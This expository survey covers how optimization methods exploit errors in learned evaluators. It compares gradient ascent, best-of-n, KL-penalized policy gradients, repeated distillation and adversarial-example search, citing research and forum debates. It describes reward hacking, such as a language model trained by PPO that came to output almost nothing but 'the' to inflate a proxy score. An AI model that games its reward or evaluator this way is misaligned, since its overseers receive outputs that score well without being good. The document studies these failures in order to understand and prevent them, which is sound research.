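*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a reason to expect that evaluators' outputs often change in directions their training data do not cover, which suggests that the first row of the table is not just a curiosity. The paper studies a network with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Each training update changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs. Since no training input has a component outside the subspace, the part of the weights that points outside it keeps the random values it had before training.

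The network's score therefore has a slope in those directions that no data ever shaped. Let ℓ of the d input directions lie outside the data subspace, and let k of the m hidden units be active on some input. With high probability, the part of the input gradient that points outside the subspace has norm at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If half of the units are active and 90% of the directions lie outside the data, the bound is about 0.47. Under further conditions, that is steep enough for a change that is small relative to the input to reverse the network's decision, which is one explanation for adversarial images.

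Real images lie fairly close to a subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalizing large weights during training, reduces the network's slope in directions outside the subspace. Their proof covers only a simple network in which the second layer stays fixed, so it gives a mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the effect in modern evaluators. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) applies the same analysis to text classifiers.

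### Gradient steps through a generator

A gradient method can follow the generator's own pattern of variation if it changes the generator's input instead of its output. Suppose the generator turns a latent vector z, with independent standard normal components, into an output x = g(z). Let J be the matrix of derivatives of x with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to z is Jᵀ∇U. A step λJᵀ∇U in z then moves the output, to first order, by

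Δx = λJJᵀ∇U

For a linear generator, JJᵀ is exactly the covariance matrix Σ of its outputs. The latent step moves the output by λΣ∇U, so the ratio of V's rise to U's is (∇V·Σ∇U)/(∇U·Σ∇U), the same as for sampling. In the example above, a latent gradient step would raise the true score by 0.999 units per unit of proxy score, compared with 0.10 for a step on the output itself.

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) derived this first-order formula in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, where they sought to explain image classifiers by finding realistic versions of an image that a classifier would label differently. They proved that for well-trained generators, the matrix JJᵀ suppresses directions that lead away from the data, and that the suppression becomes complete as the data concentrate on a thin surface. In one experiment, they started with a photograph of a person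 whom the classifier labelled as not blond. Gradient steps on the pixels added what looked like noise, while steps in latent space changed recognizable features. Both made the classifier about 99% confident that the person was blond. Simpler classifiers that were not used in the search also tended to label the latent-space images as blond, but not the pixel-space images.

Small gradient steps match sampling in how much score they gain for a given departure from the generator's distribution, but larger steps can go much further than sampling can in practice. A latent step of length 10 goes ten standard deviations out, which sampling would need around 10²³ draws to reach. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that repeated latent steps can take z into regions where the generator extrapolates and produces unrealistic outputs. The evaluator can also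 make errors on realistic outputs. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compares several latent-space methods and finds that many of their images still fool the classifier without showing the intended change.

Reward backpropagation also sends the gradient through a generator, but it changes the weights, so the relevant matrix is J_θ, the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. A small update moves the output by λJ_θJ_θᵀ∇U. Suppose a generator produces x = m + Az from noise z, and training adjusts only the average output m. Then J_θ is the identity matrix, and each update moves every output by λ∇U, just as gradient ascent on the output would. Training can move outputs in the error's direction even if the generator's noise never varied them in that direction. Whether backpropagation behaves like sampling or like input-gradient ascent therefore depends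 partly on which weights the developer trains.

### Spikes, ripples and curvature

All of this assumes constant slopes, and is best read as an illustration. Real evaluators curve, and their errors have peaks.

Gradient ascent exploits an error more easily than sampling does when the error has a sharp peak and a broad base. Suppose an error forms a hill in ten dimensions, and the part with a dangerously high score has a tenth of the hill's radius. That part fills only (1/10)¹⁰ of the hill's volume, so a random draw that lands on the hill has a one in ten billion chance of hitting it. Gradient ascent can climb there from any point on the slope. However, gradient ascent will miss an isolated flaw with no slope around it unless it happens to start there, while best-of-n will find the flaw once n is large enough, as in the rare-flaw example.

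Many small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose each of 10,000 components contributes a ripple to the error, W = 0.01 Σᵢ sin(ωxᵢ). At a random output the ripples mostly cancel, and the error has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Best-of-1,000 would reach an error of only about 2.3, even if it selected on the error alone. Gradient ascent can move every component to its nearest crest, for a total error of 100. If ω is large, the crests are so close that the output barely changes. The gap is another effect of high dimension, because the total error grows with the number of components d when the ripples align, but only with √d when they mostly cancel.

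For very small steps, gradient ascent gains ∇V·∇U in true score for every ‖∇U‖² in proxy score, with both gradients taken at the current output. Curvature changes these gradients as the output moves, so the ratio at the start can be a poor guide to later steps. Suppose that moving an output b units from what is familiar lowers the true score by b²/2 and raises the proxy score by 3b. The true score is flat at b = 0, so the linear formula shows no loss. A move of 0.1 lowers the true score by only 0.005, but a move of 10 lowers it by 50 while raising the proxy score by 30.

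Curvature can also lower the scores of random steps. In Dailey and colleagues' experiments on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 perturbed models did worse than the original for long stretches of training. Keeping the best of the 30 would have made the model worse during those stretches, but the weighted average kept improving it. In high dimensions all the perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by similar amounts, and the remaining differences still indicate the direction of the gradient. A short step towards the best of the 30 also improved the model, but clearly less than the average did.

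### Garrabrant's question and an experiment

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, asked how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law. He had been treating optimization as drawing many points and keeping the one with the highest score, but he suspected that this was a poor model of local search. He particularly worried that local search might exploit a learned model of human approval in ways that sampling would not.

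He proposed an experiment that compares local search with sampling at the same proxy score. It uses a true function V, a proxy U and a distribution of starting points. The experimenter draws two sets of points from the distribution, leaves one set alone, and improves each point in the other by local search on U. The experimenter then takes the points from both sets whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow, high band and compares their average true scores. If the untouched points have the higher average V, local search yields lower true scores than sampling does for similar proxy scores.

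Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen compared random sampling with gradient ascent, using a neural network as the true function. It had ten inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers of ten units. They first trained it on 1,023 random points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could learn them very easily. The proxy was a network of the same size, trained on the true function's values at 50 random points. They drew a million points uniformly, then took 50 gradient steps from each to raise its proxy score. They sorted the original points and the optimized points into narrow bands of proxy score, compared the true scores within each band, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

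At equal proxy scores, gradient-optimized points fairly consistently had lower true scores than sampled points. As a check, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen replaced the gradient steps with best-of-100 selection. The difference vanished, because selecting on the proxy score cannot change the average true score among points with the same proxy score.

The linear formula predicts a tie here, because points drawn uniformly from a box vary equally in all ten directions, making Σ proportional to I. The gap must therefore come from non-linear effects. Fifty values spread over a ten-dimensional box only weakly constrain the proxy's slopes between them, and gradient ascent follows whatever slopes the network happens to have. Unless the points are confined, gradient steps can also carry them out of the box, where the proxy has no data.

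Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained the proxy to match the true function's gradient at the sampled points instead of its values. This reversed the result. At equal proxy scores, the gradient-optimized points were now better on the true function than the random ones.

The most likely explanation for this is the winner's curse. A proxy with accurate slopes can still be wrong about the overall level in different regions. Suppose the error W makes up half of a random point's U on average, as in the earlier normal example, but hardly changes near any one point. A random point with U = 4 then has an average V of 2, while a point that climbs from U = 0 to U = 4 with W constant has an average V of 4. Gradient ascent can therefore beat selection when the evaluator's errors are large but locally flat. A gradient also supplies more information than a value, ten numbers rather than one in ten dimensions,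 but that alone would not explain the result, because a more accurate proxy should only shrink the gap towards zero.

Researchers had already proposed training networks on gradients for other purposes. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method that fits a network to a function's derivatives as well as its values. Researchers in automated design have pursued the idea because designers often run gradient ascent on a learned stand-in for an expensive test. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) observes that the success of this approach depends on how accurately the stand-in estimates the gradient. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) trains on gradients from many synthetic functions, so that a stand-in can learn useful gradients even where real data are scarce.

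This remedy is hard to apply to human judgments, because a labeller can say which of two images is better but not how the quality would change with each of a million pixel values. Comparisons between very similar outputs give some information about slopes, but only along the directions in which the outputs differ.

### Replies about the landscape

Most replies to Garrabrant held that which method is safer depends on the shapes of V and W. John Maxwell expected gradient ascent to do worse at equal proxy scores when the error has many narrow peaks with broad bases. He also pointed out that gradient ascent on U still tends to raise V. If the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the gradient of U is positively correlated with the gradient of V, even where the error is much steeper. A point that starts between two error peaks tends to climb the one where V is higher.

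Maxwell therefore suggested comparing the best few results from each method instead of results with equal proxy scores. He predicted that gradient ascent would do better, because it would reach further and find points high on both V and W. This comparison answers a different question from Garrabrant's, but it may be more useful to someone who wants the best output. The prediction assumes that errors are about as large everywhere. Maxwell noted that a learned model probably makes larger errors away from its training data, so most of the score at the highest-scoring points might come from error.

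Another respondent also attributed the difference to how much approval each method's plan would get. They expected sampling to usually stop at a plan that people barely approve of, and local search to produce one with very high approval. They would have been about equally worried by both methods if sampling had needed an enormous number of draws to find an acceptable plan.

Others doubted that random functions could settle the question. If the error is unrelated to everything else, picking the highest proxy score is still the best bet, and the only problem is the winner's curse. Serious failures come from trade-offs, as when a factory judged on the number of nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones. These trade-offs appear only when a system is near the limit of what it can do. A factory with plenty of slack can make more nails without making them worse, and a randomly generated function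 starts with plenty of slack.

One reply argued that local search could be the safer method, using Garrabrant's example of an AI system that designs rockets for human approval. A working rocket probably has many nearly working rockets around it, so local search can reach it through gradual improvements. Small changes would ruin a design that wins approval by trickery, such as one that spells out a message to the person judging it. Sampling could find such a design by chance, but local search rarely would.

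That is plausible when a person judges whole designs. It is less plausible for a neural network that scores raw pixels, because the slopes Melamed and colleagues describe exist around every familiar input and are unrelated to quality.

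## Policy gradients and repeated selection

Like best-of-n, policy-gradient training uses only the scores of sampled outputs, but it changes the generator's weights, so each round samples from the generator as updated by the previous one. How it exploits an evaluator's errors depends largely on how strongly it favours the highest scores.

### How a policy gradient reweights samples

The gradient of the expected score is E[U∇log π], where π(x) is the probability that the generator produces x. Developers usually subtract a baseline b, such as the average score, from every U. This does not change the expected gradient, because probabilities always sum to 1:

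E[∇log π] = Σₓ π(x) · ∇π(x)/π(x) = ∇ Σₓ π(x) = ∇1 = 0

The gradient is therefore

∇E[U] = E[(U − b)∇log π]

For each sampled output, ∇log π is the direction in weight space that makes that output more likely, and U − b sets how far and which way to move along it. If three samples score 1, 2 and 6 and the baseline is their average of 3, the values of U − b are −2, −1 and +3. The update makes the third output more likely and the other two less likely.

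In the natural policy gradient, an idealized version of policy gradient training, a small step of size η multiplies the probability of each output x by about 1 + η(U(x) − Ū), where U(x) is the output's score and Ū is the generator's current average score. After many steps with total size T, the probabilities are proportional to π₀(x)·exp(T·U(x)), so training reweights the base distribution π₀ by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

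Real training departs from this ideal because it must sample an output before reinforcing it. A run that draws ten million outputs will probably never sample one with a probability of one in a billion. Training can still reach such an output gradually if the intermediate outputs also score well.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Language-model developers usually penalize the generator for moving away from the base distribution. They maximize

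E_π[U] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, let π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(U(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

E_π[U] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π = π*. The best generator therefore produces each output with probability proportional to its base probability times exp(U/β). A weaker penalty has the same effect as a longer run of the idealized training.

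Best-of-n instead multiplies the base probability by n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, which depends only on the output's rank and never exceeds n. The table compares the two multipliers for normally distributed base scores, with n = 100 and β chosen so that both methods have a KL divergence of 3.6 nats.

| Score, in standard deviations above the base average | Best-of-100 | KL-penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.03 |
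| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 87 | 86 |
| 5 | 100 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 13 billion |

The two methods behave similarly on ordinary outputs. The average proxy score is 2.5 standard deviations above the base average for best-of-100 and 2.7 for the KL-penalized optimum. But suppose one output in a billion has a flaw that gives it a score ten standard deviations above average. Best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten million prompts, while the optimum for the same β produces it about 93% of the time.

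An isolated flaw with base probability p becomes common under best-of-n only when n approaches 1/p, no matter how high it scores. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, it becomes common roughly when Δ/β exceeds log(1/p), where Δ is its score advantage over ordinary outputs. Under the penalty, a large enough scoring error can therefore make any such flaw common, however rare it is at first.

Both methods weight an output only by its proxy score U, so neither changes the average V among outputs with the same U. An ideal KL-penalized generator would therefore tie with best-of-n in Garrabrant's test at equal proxy scores. The two can still differ when only their average proxy scores are equal, because they spread their outputs differently over high and low scores.

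### A million sentences and one flaw

In a forum discussion about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a commenter called davidad argued that training is worse than filtering. In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent, and he argued that filtering preserves this correlation while training can improve the appearance alone. Buck (2022), in the discussion of *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, replied that KL-penalized training ends at the exponentially reweighted base distribution, which should not generally cause more of this problem than best-of-n.

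Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed only if the evaluator never scores an output far too high. Suppose there are a million normal sentences, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one flawed sentence with a score of 100,000. Keeping only scores above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal sentences and the flawed one, so a random draw from these returns the flawed sentence about once in 10,000 draws. LawrenceC wrote that with a KL penalty, it is very hard or impossible to choose a β that improves the scores without making the generator repeat the flawed sentence.

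If all the sentences start out equally likely, the formula for the optimum confirms this.

| β | Share of outputs that are the flaw | Average score of the other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 50.1 |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 99 |

When the penalty is weak enough to improve the normal sentences noticeably, the generator already produces almost nothing but the flaw. Fixing the KL divergence instead of β does not help much. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats. At the same divergence, the KL-penalized optimum produces the flaw 38% of the time, and its other sentences still score about 50 on average.

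LawrenceC's condition suggests clipping extreme scores as a remedy. If the developer caps every score at 100, the flaw scores the same as the best normal sentences, and with β = 1 the generator produces it about once in 10,000 times. To set the cap, the developer must know roughly how high legitimate scores go.

Elsewhere in the thread, Buck clarified that the two methods give different distributions, and claimed that nobody can say which gives worse results at a particular reward level without further assumptions about how the overseer's score and true utility vary together. The example is consistent with this, since the same arithmetic would favour the KL-penalized generator if the sentence scored 100,000 really were a thousand times better than the rest. The example also describes the end point of ideal training. A real run with far fewer than a million draws would probably never find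 the flaw, unless similar sentences also scored unusually well.

LawrenceC also doubted that best-of-n would be safe if it searched as far as reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning often finds sentences about 30 nats from the base distribution, and finding one by sampling would take around 10¹³ draws. Nobody runs best-of-n at that scale, so its good record may partly reflect the smaller scale at which people have used it.

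### When the generator cannot follow the ideal weights

The exponential formula assumes that the generator can represent any reweighting of its outputs. In the same thread, Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, gave an example of a generator that cannot. The model combines three components in shares that add up to 1. The first makes outputs both true and persuasive, the second only true, and the third only persuasive. Because the first component contributes to both qualities, the model's more persuasive samples also tend to be truer, so filtering for persuasiveness raises truth. Training for persuasiveness, however, gives the whole share to whichever component is most persuasive on average. If that is the third, average truth falls to zero.

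Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, replied that with a KL penalty, such a gap can arise only because the model cannot produce the reweighted distribution. Without a penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent. Marks doubted that the example explains the overoptimization seen in practice, because best-of-n also overoptimizes real reward models but does not do so in the example.

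The linear model of the previous section shows how much the penalty can matter. In its main example, the error was steep in directions where outputs had a variance of only 0.0001, compared with 1 in the direction that improved true quality. V accounted for 0.999 of each unit of proxy score gained by sampling, but only 0.10 of each unit gained by a gradient step. Suppose training adjusts only the generator's average output m. On average, an unpenalized policy gradient moves m along ∇U, as backpropagation does, so V's share is 0.10. The KL-penalized optimum moves m by Σ∇U/β, which is the same direction that sampling moves it, so V's share is 0.999.

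The difference arises because the penalty depends on how far m moves relative to the generator's normal variation in that direction. Moving m by 0.03 in the error's direction gives a penalty of 4.5 nats, the same as moving it by 3 in the direction that improves true quality. The penalty therefore protects well against steep errors in directions where the generator hardly varies, but poorly against rare outputs with enormous scores.

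### Heavy-tailed errors

The tail of an evaluator's error distribution describes how often it makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed and normal distributions are light-tailed.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post that preceded the paper, explains why this matters. If a normal variable is at least four standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is also at least five above is less than 1%. When V and W are normal, extreme values of either are so rare that a high total usually combines a moderately high V with a moderately high W. With heavy tails, a very large value is not much less likely than a large one, so a high total usually comes almost entirely from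 one variable, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

Kwa and colleagues first prove that a KL penalty cannot limit the average of a heavy-tailed score. For any such score with a finite mean, some reweighted distribution has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. Those outputs then contribute at least c to the average, and the cost in nats is about

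(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the outputs above the threshold add at least as much to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. For a normal distribution, the divergence grows with t instead, because log[1/P(U > t)] grows like t²/2. By a second theorem, if the tails are light, a bounded KL divergence bounds the average score, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

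A third theorem extends the construction to language models. Since the evaluator scores only the finished text, one can reweight the distribution over whole texts and then calculate the next-token probabilities that produce it. Therefore, if the error is heavy-tailed and the true score is light-tailed, some generators that differ very little from the base model have enormous proxy scores but true scores no better than the base model's.

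The result is more favourable when V and W are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit. As β approaches zero, the true score of the KL-penalized optimum then grows without bound. The reason is that exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(W/β). With independent errors, the optimum gives V exactly the distribution it would have if the evaluator were perfect, and the error only adds to the KL cost. (This needs tails that fall faster than every exponential. The definition in the paper also counts exponential tails as light, but with those the weights have an infinite total once β is small enough, and no optimum exists.)

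Two further theorems consider selecting outputs whose U exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. They also assume that V and W are independent. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of V, the average V of the selected outputs returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without bound. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore eliminate the gain in V from best-of-n too, but only when selection is strong. Under a KL penalty, they can raise the average proxy score enormously while the generator stays close to the base distribution.

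These theorems show that bad generators exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may allow V to rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the evaluator, and how extreme each exploit is. Making exploits more extreme raises the average score most when they are already frequent, so the model can score higher by using the allowed divergence to make exploits more frequent than by using it to improve quality.

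### Artificial errors and real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested best-of-n on artificial scores with n up to 65,536, selecting on the sum of a true score and an error. In most cases the true score had twice the standard deviation of the error, so its correlation with the sum was about 0.89. With normal errors, the true score of the selected sample kept rising as n increased. With heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell, and the decline began around n = 100 or n = 1,000 in five of six cases. When the error distribution had infinite variance, the true score never improved significantly.

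In another experiment, they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters using PPO. The proxy score was a reward model's score, which stood in for true quality, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy score passed a billion. Each additional "the" could raise the score, so training could reach this exploit gradually without first sampling an extreme case. The researchers note that clipping the scores would have prevented the exploit.

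They then checked whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but compatible with light tails.

Random sampling misses very rare outputs, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with a reported base reward of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A generator that used it 1% of the time would be 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats from the base model. The paper reports the gain in average reward as 0.0257, but its formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. Adding the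 two rewards instead of subtracting them gives 0.0257, so perhaps the base reward was really −0.33 and the paper omitted the minus sign.

Either gain is small for 13.35 nats of KL divergence. Keeping only the best one in 630,000 base outputs would produce the same divergence and, as the researchers point out, raise the reward far more. By the rule for isolated flaws, this sequence would dominate the policy only if β were below about 0.002. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so a worse flaw may exist, but this one was far too improbable for its modest score to matter under a KL penalty.

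The finding does not make these reward models safe to optimize. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which light-tailed errors cannot cause if they are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent: answers with large errors may have features that also make them worse. Even an evaluator that is unbiased at every level of true quality can fail. In their example, V is standard normal, and the evaluator makes errors only when V lies between −1 and 1, where the errors are normal with variance 4. The highest proxy scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre outputs. (The paper gives the limit of their average V as 0, but selection still favours the top of that range, so the limit is 1.)

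### Why accurate rankings are enough only for best-of-n

Clipping works because training depends on the size of the scores. For the same reason, training can fail even with an evaluator that ranks every output correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an evaluator is always optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the candidate with the highest true score.

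For a policy gradient, the weights U − b also have to differ enough between the outputs the generator actually produces. If an evaluator gives them all nearly the same score, the gradient almost vanishes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the proxy score to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold thus makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also construct a perfectly accurate evaluator that makes training arbitrarily slow for a simplified generator with a separate adjustable weight for every output. For the same kind of generator, they construct an almost completely inaccurate evaluator that improves true quality quickly. It gives a high score to a single excellent output and ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

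The researchers used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a high-quality reward model as the source of true scores. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and also compressed the true scores without changing their order. They then put all the evaluators on a common scale and measured each one's accuracy and variance on outputs from the initial generator.

| Evaluator | Variance | Accuracy |
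|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the generator's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true score | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed true score led to much slower improvement than training on less accurate proxies. During the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. Over longer runs, the true score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes declined. Across the evaluators, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training score after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the rise in the true score.

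High variance helps only if the evaluator is accurate enough. With a bad evaluator, faster training mostly leads to faster exploitation of its errors. In a second set of experiments, with public reward models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy score for every generator tested, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce a higher true score.

Developers who rescale scores therefore face a trade-off that doesn't arise for best-of-n. Compressing the top of the scale limits how strongly training reinforces extreme errors, but it also weakens the signal that separates good outputs from excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with heavy-tailed true rewards. If its developers clip profits and losses, the agent has no reason to take very large ones into account.

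### Distilling and repeating best-of-n

Best-of-n needs n draws for every prompt. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes how to avoid the extra draws by fine-tuning the generator until a single draw resembles the winner of n draws. The developer can then repeat the process, drawing candidates from the fine-tuned generator.

The best of n outputs, each of which is already the best of m, is the best of nm original draws. So if each round reproduces the best-of-n distribution perfectly, a single draw from the generator after k rounds is equivalent to best-of-nᵏ from the base distribution. With n = 4, five rounds correspond to best-of-1,024 and ten rounds to best-of-1,048,576, though training draws only four candidates per prompt in each round.

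The limit on how much best-of-n can multiply an output's probability grows just as fast. In the earlier rare-flaw example, where one base output in 10,000 is flawed, one round of best-of-4 returns the flaw 0.04% of the time. After five rounds the generator would produce it about 10% of the time, after seven 81%, and after ten almost always. While the flaw is still rare, each round only about quadruples its probability, so a developer who judges each round separately could easily miss it.

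*BOND* (2024) compared repeated distillation, using n = 2 and n = 4, with single distillations of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The reward levelled off early in the single distillations but kept rising in the repeated ones. Both methods had essentially the same relationship between reward and KL divergence. The paper presents reaching an arbitrarily large effective n as an advantage, which is true if the evaluator is good. With a flawed evaluator, the rising reward could equally come from accumulating errors.

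Real distillation is less predictable than the formula. A flaw that occurs once in 10,000 outputs may never appear in the training data, in which case the network isn't directly trained to reproduce it. But the network also generalizes, so an exploit such as unnecessary length may spread from prompts where it was selected to other prompts.

Repeated best-of-n still uses only rankings, so on the million sentences it favors the flaw less strongly than a KL-penalized optimum does. After five ideal rounds with n = 4, the average normal sentence would score 99.9, and the generator would produce the flaw only about 0.1% of the time. After ten rounds, it would produce the flaw 65% of the time. Stopping before the flaw becomes common gives almost all the benefit, which no value of β can achieve.

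### Training for the best of k

Distillation trains a generator to produce in one sample what best-of-n would select from many. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) instead train a generator to produce good candidates for best-of-n selection. They optimize max@k, the expected highest score among k outputs.

One method applies the policy gradient to sets of k outputs and gives every output in a set the set's highest score. With n samples, each output's new score is the sum of the highest scores from all the sets of k that contain it, divided by the total number of sets of k. For example, if four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k = 3, the lowest three each receive 5.5 and the best receives 7.5. Subtracting the average leaves only the best answer with a positive weight and penalizes the other three equally, even though their original scores differ.

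The motivation was that ordinary reinforcement learning can make repeated sampling less useful. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. Its chance of solving a held-out problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had concentrated probability on fewer kinds of answer, so some correct but unlikely solutions became almost unreachable.

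They then trained with a version of max@k that also corrects for samples from slightly older copies of the generator. Each program's score was the fraction of its tests that it passed. On the same problems, the average score of a single answer rose from 0.317 to 0.370, and the average best score among 128 answers rose from 0.710 to 0.718. Several competing methods for optimizing the best of k lowered the best-of-128 average.

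Software tests are less prone to error than learned evaluators. With a flawed reward model, max@k could lead a generator to keep producing an exploit occasionally. If the generator used the exploit only 1% of the time, a set of 128 answers would have a 72% chance of including it, and best-of-128 would return it whenever it had the highest score. Tests of single answers would make such a generator look much safer than it would be when combined with selection.

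## Classifiers and design predictors: optimizing the input directly

In the simplest case, the evaluator stays frozen and the search changes only its input, such as the pixels of an image or the letters of a DNA sequence, with no generator to train. Researchers have run both gradient ascent and gradient-free search against such networks for more than a decade. For DNA, a laboratory can measure the true score of the results.

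### Small changes that reverse a classifier's answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier give an image x a chosen wrong label l. They used a gradient-based optimizer to minimize

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, the second falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

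Random changes cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hardly readable, but about half of the answers were still correct.

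This is the √d effect described in the earlier section. The adversarial change is about 0.065 × √784 = 1.8 units long. The noise with standard deviation 0.1 is about 2.8 units long, but it moves the image only about 0.1 units in the adversarial direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as an adversarial change to alter the answer even 1% of the time.

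A classifier's error rate under noise is closely related to the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the classifier's decision boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the image. Noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value then crosses it with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is only 2.3σ away. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical noisy copy is 388σ from the original, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer. At an error rate of one in a million, the boundary is still only 4.8σ away.

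Under this simple model, gradient search finds the same kind of error as random noise. A few hundred noisy copies of the input would probably include one from the same error region, and the gradient leads to that region's nearest edge. Real boundaries are less regular. Szegedy and colleagues' small networks misclassified 4% to 5% of digits under noise of standard deviation 0.3, whereas a flat boundary at the average adversarial distance would produce almost no errors. Some digits probably lie much closer to a boundary than the average, and a search for one particular wrong label can miss a nearer boundary with another label.

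Different networks also share some of these errors. Adversarial examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20% of the time, while the larger random noise never did. Some also fooled networks trained on different images of digits. Shared errors matter in DNA and protein design because researchers often use a second predictor to check designs chosen with the first.

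### Nonsense images, with and without gradients

Adversarial examples start from a real image, but in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for any image that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the classifier's scores. It stores the best image for each category, mutates a stored image at random, and keeps the mutant in any category where it scores higher than the stored image. This resembles repeated best-of-n, except that each winner becomes the starting point for new candidates.

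On MNIST, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though people could not recognize a digit in them. A classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the algorithm mutated individual pixel values, the median confidence across categories was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although confidence exceeded 99% in 45 categories.

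The researchers then changed how the algorithm produced candidates. A small network took each pixel's position and returned its colour, and mutations changed this network instead of the pixels. One mutation could therefore alter the whole image in a regular way, for example by adding stripes or symmetry. Median confidence reached 88.1% after only 5,000 generations. The classifier and the selection rule were the same in both runs. In terms of the earlier linear formula, the researchers had changed Σ, the pattern of variation among the candidates, to include more of the variation that the classifier responded to.

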